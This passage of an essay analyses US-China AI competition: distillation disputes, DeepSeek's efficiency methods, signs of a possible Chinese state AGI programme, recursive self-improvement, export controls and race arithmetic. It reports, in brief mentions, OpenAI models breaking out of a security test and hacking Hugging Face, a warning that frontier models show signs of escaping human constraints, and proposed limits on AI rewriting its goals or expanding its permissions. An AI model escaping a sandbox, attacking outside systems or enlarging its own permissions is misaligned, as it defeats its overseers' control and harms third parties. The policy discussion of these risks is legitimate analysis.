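After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%. An ordinary sentence from the web would contain only the right answer. The teacher's probabilities also show the student model which wrong answers are plausible, so each example contains more information.

Commercial services usually return text rather than full probabilities, so an outside lab uses a simpler method. It sends the teacher many questions, discards answers that fail a check (such as code that does not run), and trains the student to predict the remaining answers.

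Distillation can transfer a teacher model's style of answering, ways of breaking down a problem and use of software tools to a student model. It works best on the kinds of question the lab has asked the teacher. It does not transfer the teacher's weights, its training data or the engineering needed to run a huge cluster. The student also needs a good base model, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes. Distillation alone rarely produces a student better than its teacher, but the student can then improve without the teacher if the lab trains it on problems with checkable answers.

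Distillation is a normal technique that many labs use to make small versions of their own models. DeepSeek, for example, published smaller models that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. The dispute is about training on a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

#### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Researchers at the software company Graphistry later suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to Axios.

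The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party go further. In their November 2026 report, they say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had harvested outputs from American models to replicate those models' abilities. They conclude that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on this harvesting, and say that some American companies supply data used to train Chinese models.

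DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It said its base model had learned from the web, which contains plenty of text written by AI. Beijing rejects the wider accusations and presents them as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

The claim that Chinese labs have distilled American models is credible because companies can see who uses their services and how. It is harder to establish how much the labs gained. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 fragments of text, they would total 160 billion fragments, or about 0.5% of the 33 trillion that a large model might use in its first stage of training. But a small amount of very good data can matter a lot in post-training, where labs use far less text.

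Test results don't settle the question either. A model that does well on public tests and badly on private ones may have learned from another model's answers to familiar questions, or its developers may have prepared for the public tests in other ways. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. This fits the idea that a distilled model struggles where it has few examples to copy, but Moonshot may also have put less work into cybersecurity.

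### What Chinese labs invented

Distillation cannot explain several methods that DeepSeek developed and published. Most of them save memory or computation, which matters more to a lab that is short of chips.

In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier text as it writes. The model keeps this information so that it doesn't have to process that text again. DeepSeek reported that it took up 93% less memory than in the company's previous model. The same chips can then serve more users or handle longer documents.

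DeepSeek sparse attention, which Zhipu later adapted, reduces the computation needed to process long texts. An ordinary model compares each new fragment of text with every earlier one, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek added a quick first pass that picks out the most relevant earlier fragments, and the model makes the full comparison only with those. If the first pass picks 2,000 of 128,000 fragments, the model makes 64 times fewer full comparisons.

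A third method, group relative policy optimisation, made it cheaper to train models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each answer, and training reinforces the answers that beat the average:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Common earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. With R1, DeepSeek also showed publicly that this kind of training could produce long, self-correcting reasoning, which OpenAI had achieved but not explained.

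Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Chinese labs can still fairly be called followers in ability, but they have led in some of the methods that make capable models cheaper. They have also come close to the frontier on some measures. In July 2026, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But users' preferences are a poor test of the hardest work, and K3 was well behind in cybersecurity.

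### Whether following has a ceiling

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up". If this is right, the gap may shrink but will not close. American labs might also widen it by keeping their best models to themselves.

Mythos Preview was an accidental test of this idea. Few organisations had access to it, so Chinese labs had little chance to distil it. Yet five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to overstate a competitor's abilities. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already concluded in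 June that progress in open-weight models weakened the case for restricting access.

Restricting one model therefore did not create a long lead. But Zhipu could still use other strong American models, including GPT-5.5, which beat Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic had also announced what Mythos Preview could do, so competitors knew such abilities were possible. It would be a harder test of whether Chinese developers can keep up if all the leading American labs withheld their models for longer and with less publicity.

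Such a withdrawal would make the public gap misleading. Suppose American labs released every model nine months after finishing it, instead of three, and Chinese labs continued at the same pace. The three-month American lead in public releases would become a three-month Chinese lead, although American labs would still be six months ahead. Customers might switch to the better Chinese models on the market. American labs need revenue to pay for research, so holding back every model for long would be costly.

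The real gap would probably grow as well, because Chinese labs would lose a source of training data and get fewer hints about what works. They would still have their own researchers and methods. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much they now gain from American models, which nobody outside the labs can measure well. In the worst case for China, the gap might grow to nearly what its shortage of compute implies.

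Closed labs may have another advantage that does not depend on secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from users. A company that runs its own coding assistant can see which suggestions programmers keep and which they delete. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer normally gets none of this feedback. The article also suggests that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue brings in the investment for the next model.

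### Why a follower gives its models away

A lab with the second-best model has trouble charging as much as the leader, but it can win users who want a cheaper model or one they can adapt themselves by publishing the weights. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 60% as much.

Open weights also help with the chip shortage. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has to supply the chips to run it, so Moonshot can gain users abroad without building data centres for them. Open weights also let foreign companies keep their data on their own systems instead of sending it to China. The House committees sought documents and briefings on Chinese models from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

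American companies that trail the frontier also release their models' weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 in 2024, when it was behind OpenAI, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier, much further than K3.1 Pro. These releases show that a company can find this strategy appealing without instructions from Beijing.

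Beijing does encourage open releases, however. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also cites researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with ties that make users depend on Chinese technology. Published weights create only limited dependence, because nobody can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded. A Chinese lab would have more power over customers who need its next version or rely on its online service.

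When a lab publishes a model's weights, competitors can use its work and cloud companies can sell access to the model. The better the model, the more the lab loses this way. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A lab that expected to take the lead would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights altogether.

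## Whether Beijing would switch to a crash programme

Governments can hold back for years and then change course. The United States funded only modest uranium research from 1939 to 1941, but by the end of 1942 the Army was building a secret town at Oak Ridge. Beijing could act faster in AI. China already has the labs, researchers and data centres, so the state would mainly need to take charge of them. Several events in 2026 could be early signs of a switch, though each also has a more ordinary explanation.

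### The warning in Qiushi

The most authoritative sign appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan (青原), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

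According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls Qing Yuan's passage the strongest language on such risks in an outlet this authoritative. The wording was deliberate, because Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November. If senior officials share Qing Yuan's view, they may decide that China must not be second when an intelligence explosion starts.

But the warning is one sentence in a long article, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Some readers take it as the journal's own opinion, and some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan recommends shared safety tools, room for companies to experiment, and international projects that start with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. The article does not call for a slowdown or a national AGI project.

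It also came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although the Chinese record of the meeting gives little detail. Qiushi's editors may have been preparing readers for that diplomacy.

Milder versions of the argument appeared earlier in the year. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried a February interview in which Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), used the incident to criticise America's market-led approach, but also argued against refusing to develop AI. The November article therefore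 looks more like a stronger case for governance than a first step towards a race.

### Chinese labs and self-improvement

Chinese labs now talk openly about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a March speech to policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum, Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said there was already a practical path to it (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, set out a five-stage route to RSI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

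If recursive self-improvement made each lead grow, a country two months behind might never catch up. Chinese officials who came to believe this would have the best reason yet to pool the country's chips.

However, labs have commercial reasons to promise self-improving AI, and the term covers very different things, from a model that writes its own practice problems to one that designs its successor without help. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI but think less about artificial superintelligence (ASI). A company with those beliefs could automate much of its research without believing that the first company to succeed would win everything.

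### Tang Jie's proposal

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of Zhipu, has gone further than most by asking for national support. In August he published an article in the Party-run newspaper Guangming Daily whose title urges China to explore its own path to general AI "unswervingly". According to Guangming Online's digest, Tang calls general AI the commanding heights of future industries and admits that China still trails the world's leaders. He wants government policy, AI developers and the industries that use AI to combine into a "powerful joint force", with more top-level planning and more support for research in unexplored areas.

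Matthew Johnson, who thinks AGI is already a Party priority, could cite this as evidence that the whole-nation system is taking shape. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang regards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a critical path to AGI but warns that it would create new risks for human oversight.

The digest mentions no single command, budget or deadline, and a third of the proposal is about bringing general AI into industry, which the AI+ plan already does. Tang's company would also benefit from the support. The newspaper has no single position on the subject either. In November it published *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), in which Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, argues that society needs AI whose generality is "governable" rather than boundless. Fan thinks developers cannot build AGI first and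 add guardrails later, because a capable system may find ways around them. Tang's article would be much stronger evidence if Beijing then set up an office that could direct several labs.

### Limits on foreign access

Chinese officials have also discussed keeping the country's best models at home. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, relies on three anonymous sources. They said the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to advanced models, some of them unreleased. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may fund start-ups. Officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

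Participants in a legal roundtable in May proposed one way limits could work: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive models.

Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, sees Beijing starting to treat models as strategic assets. Other decisions fit this view. In April the state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving technology and data. A government planning a secret AGI project would want to stop models, companies and researchers from leaving China.

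But so would a government that only wanted to protect a valuable industry. Washington had just done something similar in June, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off its most advanced models. Such limits control who uses a model, but the labs still compete to build it. The strictest ideas have not yet visibly taken effect, since Zhipu later released the weights of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These talks still deserve more attention than the articles, because the ministries involved have the power to act.

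### What could change Beijing's mind

An American state project would be an obvious trigger. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned in "Superintelligence Strategy" that an American Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Beijing might prefer sabotage to a project of its own because slowing the leader could take fewer resources than overtaking it. But it might do both, especially if Washington also stopped releasing the models that Chinese labs learn from.

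Some Chinese commentators think the American government is already taking more control. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) cites talks about leading American AI companies placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. Such an arrangement would be far from a Manhattan Project, but Beijing would judge American intentions from the same kind of partial evidence that Americans use to judge China's.

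A military or cyber shock could have a similar effect. Anthropic's Mythos was a mild test. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said China needed its own version. As far as outsiders know, Beijing responded with talks about controls rather than a crash programme, and Zhipu built a model with similar hacking skills within months. An actual attack using capabilities that private Chinese labs could not match would put much more pressure on the leadership.

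More domestic chips would make a state project easier, because Beijing could fill a giant training centre without taking chips from factories and hospitals. But they would also weaken the reason for a single project, since several companies could each carry out large training runs. Pooling chips saves the most time when they are scarce, which is also when it most harms other users.

### What holds Beijing back

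That harm would be large today. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the largest training runs have grown 3.7-fold a year since 2023, one in 2026 would need:

2 × 10²⁵ × 3.7³ ≈ 10²⁷ operations

With 300,000 Nvidia H100s, this would take a little over three months. Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips equals about 880,000 H100s, so the project would use about a third of it, not counting the chips needed for experiments. Beijing would also have to explain to provinces and companies why the AI+ plan no longer came first.

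The Party's concern for control is harder to interpret. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, cites it as evidence that the Party worries mostly about its hold on politics. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reports Chen's warning that AI could be an immediate risk to Party rule. A columnist in The Straits Times likewise thinks Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026).

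Chinese policymakers do take the second danger seriously. They were already preparing for some loss-of-control risks when American researchers raised the alarm in September, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet firewall, proposed four limits in a November speech reported by Guangming Online. Under his proposal, AI could plan, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it could not rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, or independently expand its supply of resources or its permissions.

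Fang's rules would slow fully automatic recursive self-improvement, since a person would have to approve each new version. But they would not forbid a state AGI project, and a government afraid of powerful AI in private hands might want to build it under its own supervision. Fear of losing political control gives the Party a reason to avoid a reckless race, but could also lead it to nationalise the labs.

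The success of the present approach is probably a stronger restraint. Zhou Li celebrates Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for coming close to the best American models with open weights and low prices. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. Anyone who agrees with Di has little reason to copy the American spending. This restraint would weaken if the gap with American models widened for a year or two, or if American labs kept their best models to themselves.

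### How outsiders could spot a hidden programme

A secret project would leave several kinds of evidence, each with possible innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What outsiders could look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | A site with no known owner that draws hundreds of megawatts | A factory or an ordinary data centre |
| Chip allocation | Labs that receive fewer chips while factories make more | Faulty chips or a shortage of memory |
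| Researchers | Leading people who leave rival labs and do not reappear | Travel curbs or an unannounced start-up |
| Procurement | Large orders for cooling and networking from unknown companies | Traders evading export controls |
| Publication | Several labs that stop publishing at about the same time | Commercial secrecy or new export rules |

Power use alone would be weak evidence of a hidden AI data centre. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 300,000 H100s would draw about 420 megawatts. Satellite images could show the cooling equipment and power lines, but many industrial sites in China use more power. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year, at about 13.5 megawatt-hours a tonne, draws an average of 770 megawatts, and a data centre beside one might attract little notice. Hiding a data centre would get harder, because two more years of growth at the same rate would multiply the computing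 needed by nearly 14, and better chips would offset only part of that.

A sudden loss of chip supply at Alibaba or Tencent would be a stronger sign of a crash programme. Both companies report their spending to shareholders, and their managers would have to explain the loss. The main weakness of this method is that it could miss smuggled chips.

A sudden halt in publishing can also reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Outsiders could detect a secret Chinese AI programme the same way as long as most labs publish. If Beijing restricted all its best models, outsiders would lose this clue, and might also mistake an ordinary export rule for the start of such a programme.

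The EUV project is a good reason for caution about all these methods, because its engineers finished a prototype months before Reuters described the laboratory. Outsiders could miss a small AGI research group just as easily. A large AI project would be harder to hide, because it would need as much electricity as a town and chips that every Chinese lab is trying to buy, whereas the EUV prototype fits on one factory floor and needs parts that few others want.

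A simple formula shows how much the lack of evidence should count. If *p* is the chance that a secret project exists, judged before looking, and *m* is the chance that outsiders would miss it, then after an unsuccessful search:

chance that it exists = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that China has a hidden AGI project, then sees no sign of one. For a small group that outsiders would miss 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. For a huge training project that they would miss 20% of the time, it falls to about 2%. If the EUV case persuaded the analyst to raise that 20% to 50%, the chance would instead fall to about 5%. The inputs are guesses, but they show why the EUV project should make people less certain that China has no giant hidden AGI project, without making one likely.

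### Two mistakes about atomic bombs

The scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project had good reasons to fear a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But in 1942, as the US Army was taking over the American work, German officials decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and kept their own effort small.

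The Americans learned this in late 1944, when an intelligence team found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because of the German threat, left Los Alamos. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. The early fear was reasonable given what the scientists knew, but by the time anyone could check it, the programme had acquired other purposes and become hard to stop. An American AGI project built on a mistaken belief about China could be just as hard to stop, and might provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat.

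American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. On 20 September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The United States had been planning its defence as if its nuclear monopoly would last for years. Four months after announcing the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, with little time to consider whether an agreement could prevent both sides from building it.

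The American estimates had relied heavily on analysts' judgments of how much uranium ore Moscow could get. Estimates of Chinese AI now rely on chips in a similar way, and an official count could miss a lot of computing power because Nvidia hardware is being smuggled into China.

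## What following means for the race to AGI

A six-month lag in models could put a country out of the race to AGI or hardly matter, depending on how AI changes the speed of AI research. That is a question about technology rather than Beijing's intentions. People who agree that China is following still draw opposite conclusions about what the United States should do.

### A sudden jump or a steady climb

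Recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes in degrees. Labs have used AI for years to write code and use their chips more efficiently. Rhodium Group thinks "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be getting close. The main disagreement is over whether full RSI would give the leader a decisive advantage or bring gains that build up gradually.

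In Amadori and colleagues' scenario, each better model speeds up work on the next, so even a small lead grows. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow this down, but AI could help design better chips and produce them faster. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In this scenario, a fast follower would run out of time to copy the leader.

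Others expect practical obstacles to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Some analysts it cites think spies would soon erase any advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If these sceptics are right, a country could trail in AI for years and still defend itself. A follower with its own chips could eventually catch up or overtake the leader, as China did in solar panels.

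AI research seems to be speeding up. Dario Amodei, who can see this from the inside as chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The public gap between American and Chinese models did not widen that autumn. But faster research may still hurt followers, because the gap in ability can grow even when the gap in months stays the same.

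### The arithmetic of a lag

Suppose AI makes the leader's research *s* times as fast as usual, and the follower reaches the same stage *T* months later. During those months the leader makes *s* × *T* months of ordinary progress, so when the follower reaches that stage:

lead = s × T

If a follower stays six months behind the leader while research runs at four times the usual speed, it is two years of ordinary progress behind. At ten times the usual speed, it would be five years behind. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a tenfold speedup, or a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

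The result changes when the follower's research speeds up too. If it also runs at four times the usual speed, the lead stays at two years of ordinary progress, but the follower can now cover that distance in six months. More generally, if the follower's research runs at *f* times the usual speed, then after another *t* months:

lead = s × T + (s − f) × t

Dividing the lead by *f* gives the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. The table starts with a six-month lag and a leader moving at four times the usual speed, and shows the position a year after the follower reaches the same stage.

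| Follower's research speed | Leader's lead in ordinary progress | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 60 months | 60 months |
| 2 times | 48 months | 24 months |
| 4 times | 24 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | About 2½ months |

A follower six months behind stays six months behind, however fast both sides go, if automated researchers speed up its work as much as the leader's, and falls further behind every month if they speed it up less. Which happens probably depends on chips, because automated researchers run on them. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute could run about a seventh as many copies of the same model. Its research might still be more than a seventh as fast, since extra researchers partly repeat each other's work.

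The leader could also run out of easy improvements. If its research fell back to the usual speed just as the follower's reached four times that speed, the follower would gain three months every month and make up the two years in eight months.

The table also shows why a constant delay might not reassure the follower. Six months could be long enough for a leader with models two years more advanced to disable a rival's data centres, even though it is a short wait for a better chatbot. Whether RSI is decisive depends partly on what the leader is able and willing to do before the follower reaches the same level.

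### Early AGI and late AGI

The United States has far more compute now, while China is building the capacity to make its own chips. An early breakthrough would therefore favour the United States, and a late one would give China time to catch up. If the leader has *R* times as much compute, and the two countries' compute grows by factors of *a* (leader) and *c* (follower) each year, the follower draws level after:

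years = ln R ÷ ln (c ÷ a)

In one of Rhodium's scenarios, the United States has seven times as much compute as China in 2027. If US compute then doubled every year, China would catch up around 2032 if it tripled its own compute every year, or around 2036 if it grew it 2.5-fold a year. If China's compute also only doubled every year, it would never catch up. These growth rates are only illustrations, and China's shortage of advanced memory makes the faster ones hard to reach soon.

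If full recursive self-improvement came in 2028, most of China's new chip factories would be too late to affect the outcome. If it came in the late 2030s, they might matter more than any model that exists today. Experts disagree by decades about the timing. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts are now much shorter, with many experts expecting AGI within ten years. Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia chips and build up its own suppliers looks sensible if the older estimate is right, but risky if the newer ones are.

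### What each account implies

The four accounts of Chinese policy lead to different positions in each kind of race.

| Account | If RSI soon gives the leader a decisive jump | If the gains are gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing has made AGI a state goal | China loses unless it pools its chips, steals the leader's work or sabotages it | China is a determined rival with time to fix its chip shortage |
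| Beijing wants AI in use | China has prepared for the wrong contest | China may get more out of each model, including copied ones |
| The crash programme is in chips | The new chips arrive too late | China could draw level or overtake in the 2030s |
| Rival firms and provinces set the pace | Several labs race, each with too few chips | Competition lowers costs and leaves a few strong companies |

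A decisive jump would be bad for China in all four accounts. Gradual progress would be much better for China, especially if it uses AI well. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat models' abilities as decisive while manufacturing, energy and engineering talent "fade into the background". If progress is gradual, these three may matter more than a few months' lead in models, and China is strong in all three.

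### The dispute over export controls

Amodei has argued since at least early 2025 that export controls could give the United States time to be cautious. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he gave the hypothetical example of a two-year American lead, six months of which could be used to make AI safe. By September 2026 he was calling for labs to slow down, citing the speed of progress and the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used the time to learn how to control their models.

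In his three-step plan, labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Washington should hold "the line on export controls" while it pursues coordination with China. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As Rhodium Group explains, if full RSI is dangerous enough to need limits on its pace, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

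Controls create a lead, but they don't make anyone use it to improve safety. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). If American labs keep going at full speed, tighter controls will lengthen the lead without making AI development safer. Anthropic has begun to slow down a little. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

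Jensen Huang argued against tighter export controls as chief executive of Nvidia, until he resigned in November at the board's request during the Megaspeed scandal. According to Rhodium, he and his allies see recursive self-improvement (RSI) as another step in the normal development of AI. They think controls push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Paul Triolo also criticises the controls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, linking them to a belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first will win.

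Huang is probably right that controls help Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. Washington can't keep China dependent on chips that Beijing discourages companies from buying. Beijing makes the policy, although the smuggling and renting of chips suggest that Chinese labs would happily stay dependent for longer.

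Much of this dispute is about when AGI will arrive. Suppose export controls reduce China's compute in 2027 but give it a stronger chip industry in 2033. The United States benefits if the decisive moment comes in 2029 but is worse off if it comes in 2036. Someone who expects no decisive moment would mostly care about the lost sales. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia sells chips.

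### How much room a close follower leaves

Amodei's 2025 example assumed a lead of two years, but by public measures Chinese models are two to ten months behind. If the gap is two months, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use it up. Those who want America to go faster conclude that it has no time for caution, while those who want tighter controls conclude that it must get further ahead before it can be cautious. Anthropic makes the second argument, saying that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

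A follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American AI development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that the need for a global agreement depends on the assumption that China might otherwise take the lead.

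A rough calculation shows how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up:

longest pause = lead ÷ share of its usual pace that the follower could keep up alone

If the leader were three months ahead and the follower could keep up half its usual pace during a pause, the leader could pause for six months before the follower caught up. If the follower could keep up 90% of its pace, the pause could last only about three months and ten days. With an eight-month lead and a follower at half pace, it could last 16 months. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of its pace the follower could keep up. DeepSeek's inventions suggest that the share is well above zero, and the accusations of distillation suggest that it is below 100%.

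The calculation uses the lead in public models, but American labs may have better private ones. It also leaves out competition within the United States. An American lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to other American labs before it had to worry about China. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

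### How a mistaken belief could start a race

In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. An American Manhattan Project for AGI could create this dilemma even if China has no such project.

The United States and China could end up in a race to AGI even if neither government wants one. If Congress paid for a secret national project because it believed China already had one, Beijing would see restricted sites, a huge budget and a stated aim of reaching AGI first. Chinese leaders couldn't be sure that the United States would use AGI only to defend itself, so they might pool the country's chips and stop labs from publishing. American analysts might then treat these steps as proof that China had a national project from the start.

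AI makes such misunderstandings more likely because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each think they were ahead and go into a crisis expecting to win. A race might also tempt a weaker nuclear power to save time by letting AI make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Even the winner of the race could lose control of the AI it had built.

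Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other country does, so whether China had a Manhattan Project wouldn't change the choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing creates catastrophic risks even for the likely winner. To see how much that could matter, suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 points and racing alone is worth only 3. If *p* is the chance that China races, then for the United States:

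value of holding back = 4 × (1 − p)

value of racing = 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Holding back is better whenever *p* is below one third. At 10%, holding back is worth 3.6 points and racing is worth 2.9. At 60%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 2.4. The points are invented, but they illustrate why evidence about China should change American policy only if it moves *p* across one third.

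American policy can also change *p*. If an American project raised the chance of a Chinese one from 10% to 70%, the United States would face a more dangerous rival and could expect only 2.3 points from racing, compared with 3.6 from restraint.

### Whether China would compete anyway

Many supporters of an American project would reply that China will compete whatever the United States does. If so, *p* is fixed and American restraint achieves nothing. They have good evidence that China is competing. Seven years before the USCC proposed a Manhattan Project, the State Council set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. DeepSeek and Moonshot say they want AGI for their own reasons, and the EUV programme would probably continue even if relations improved.

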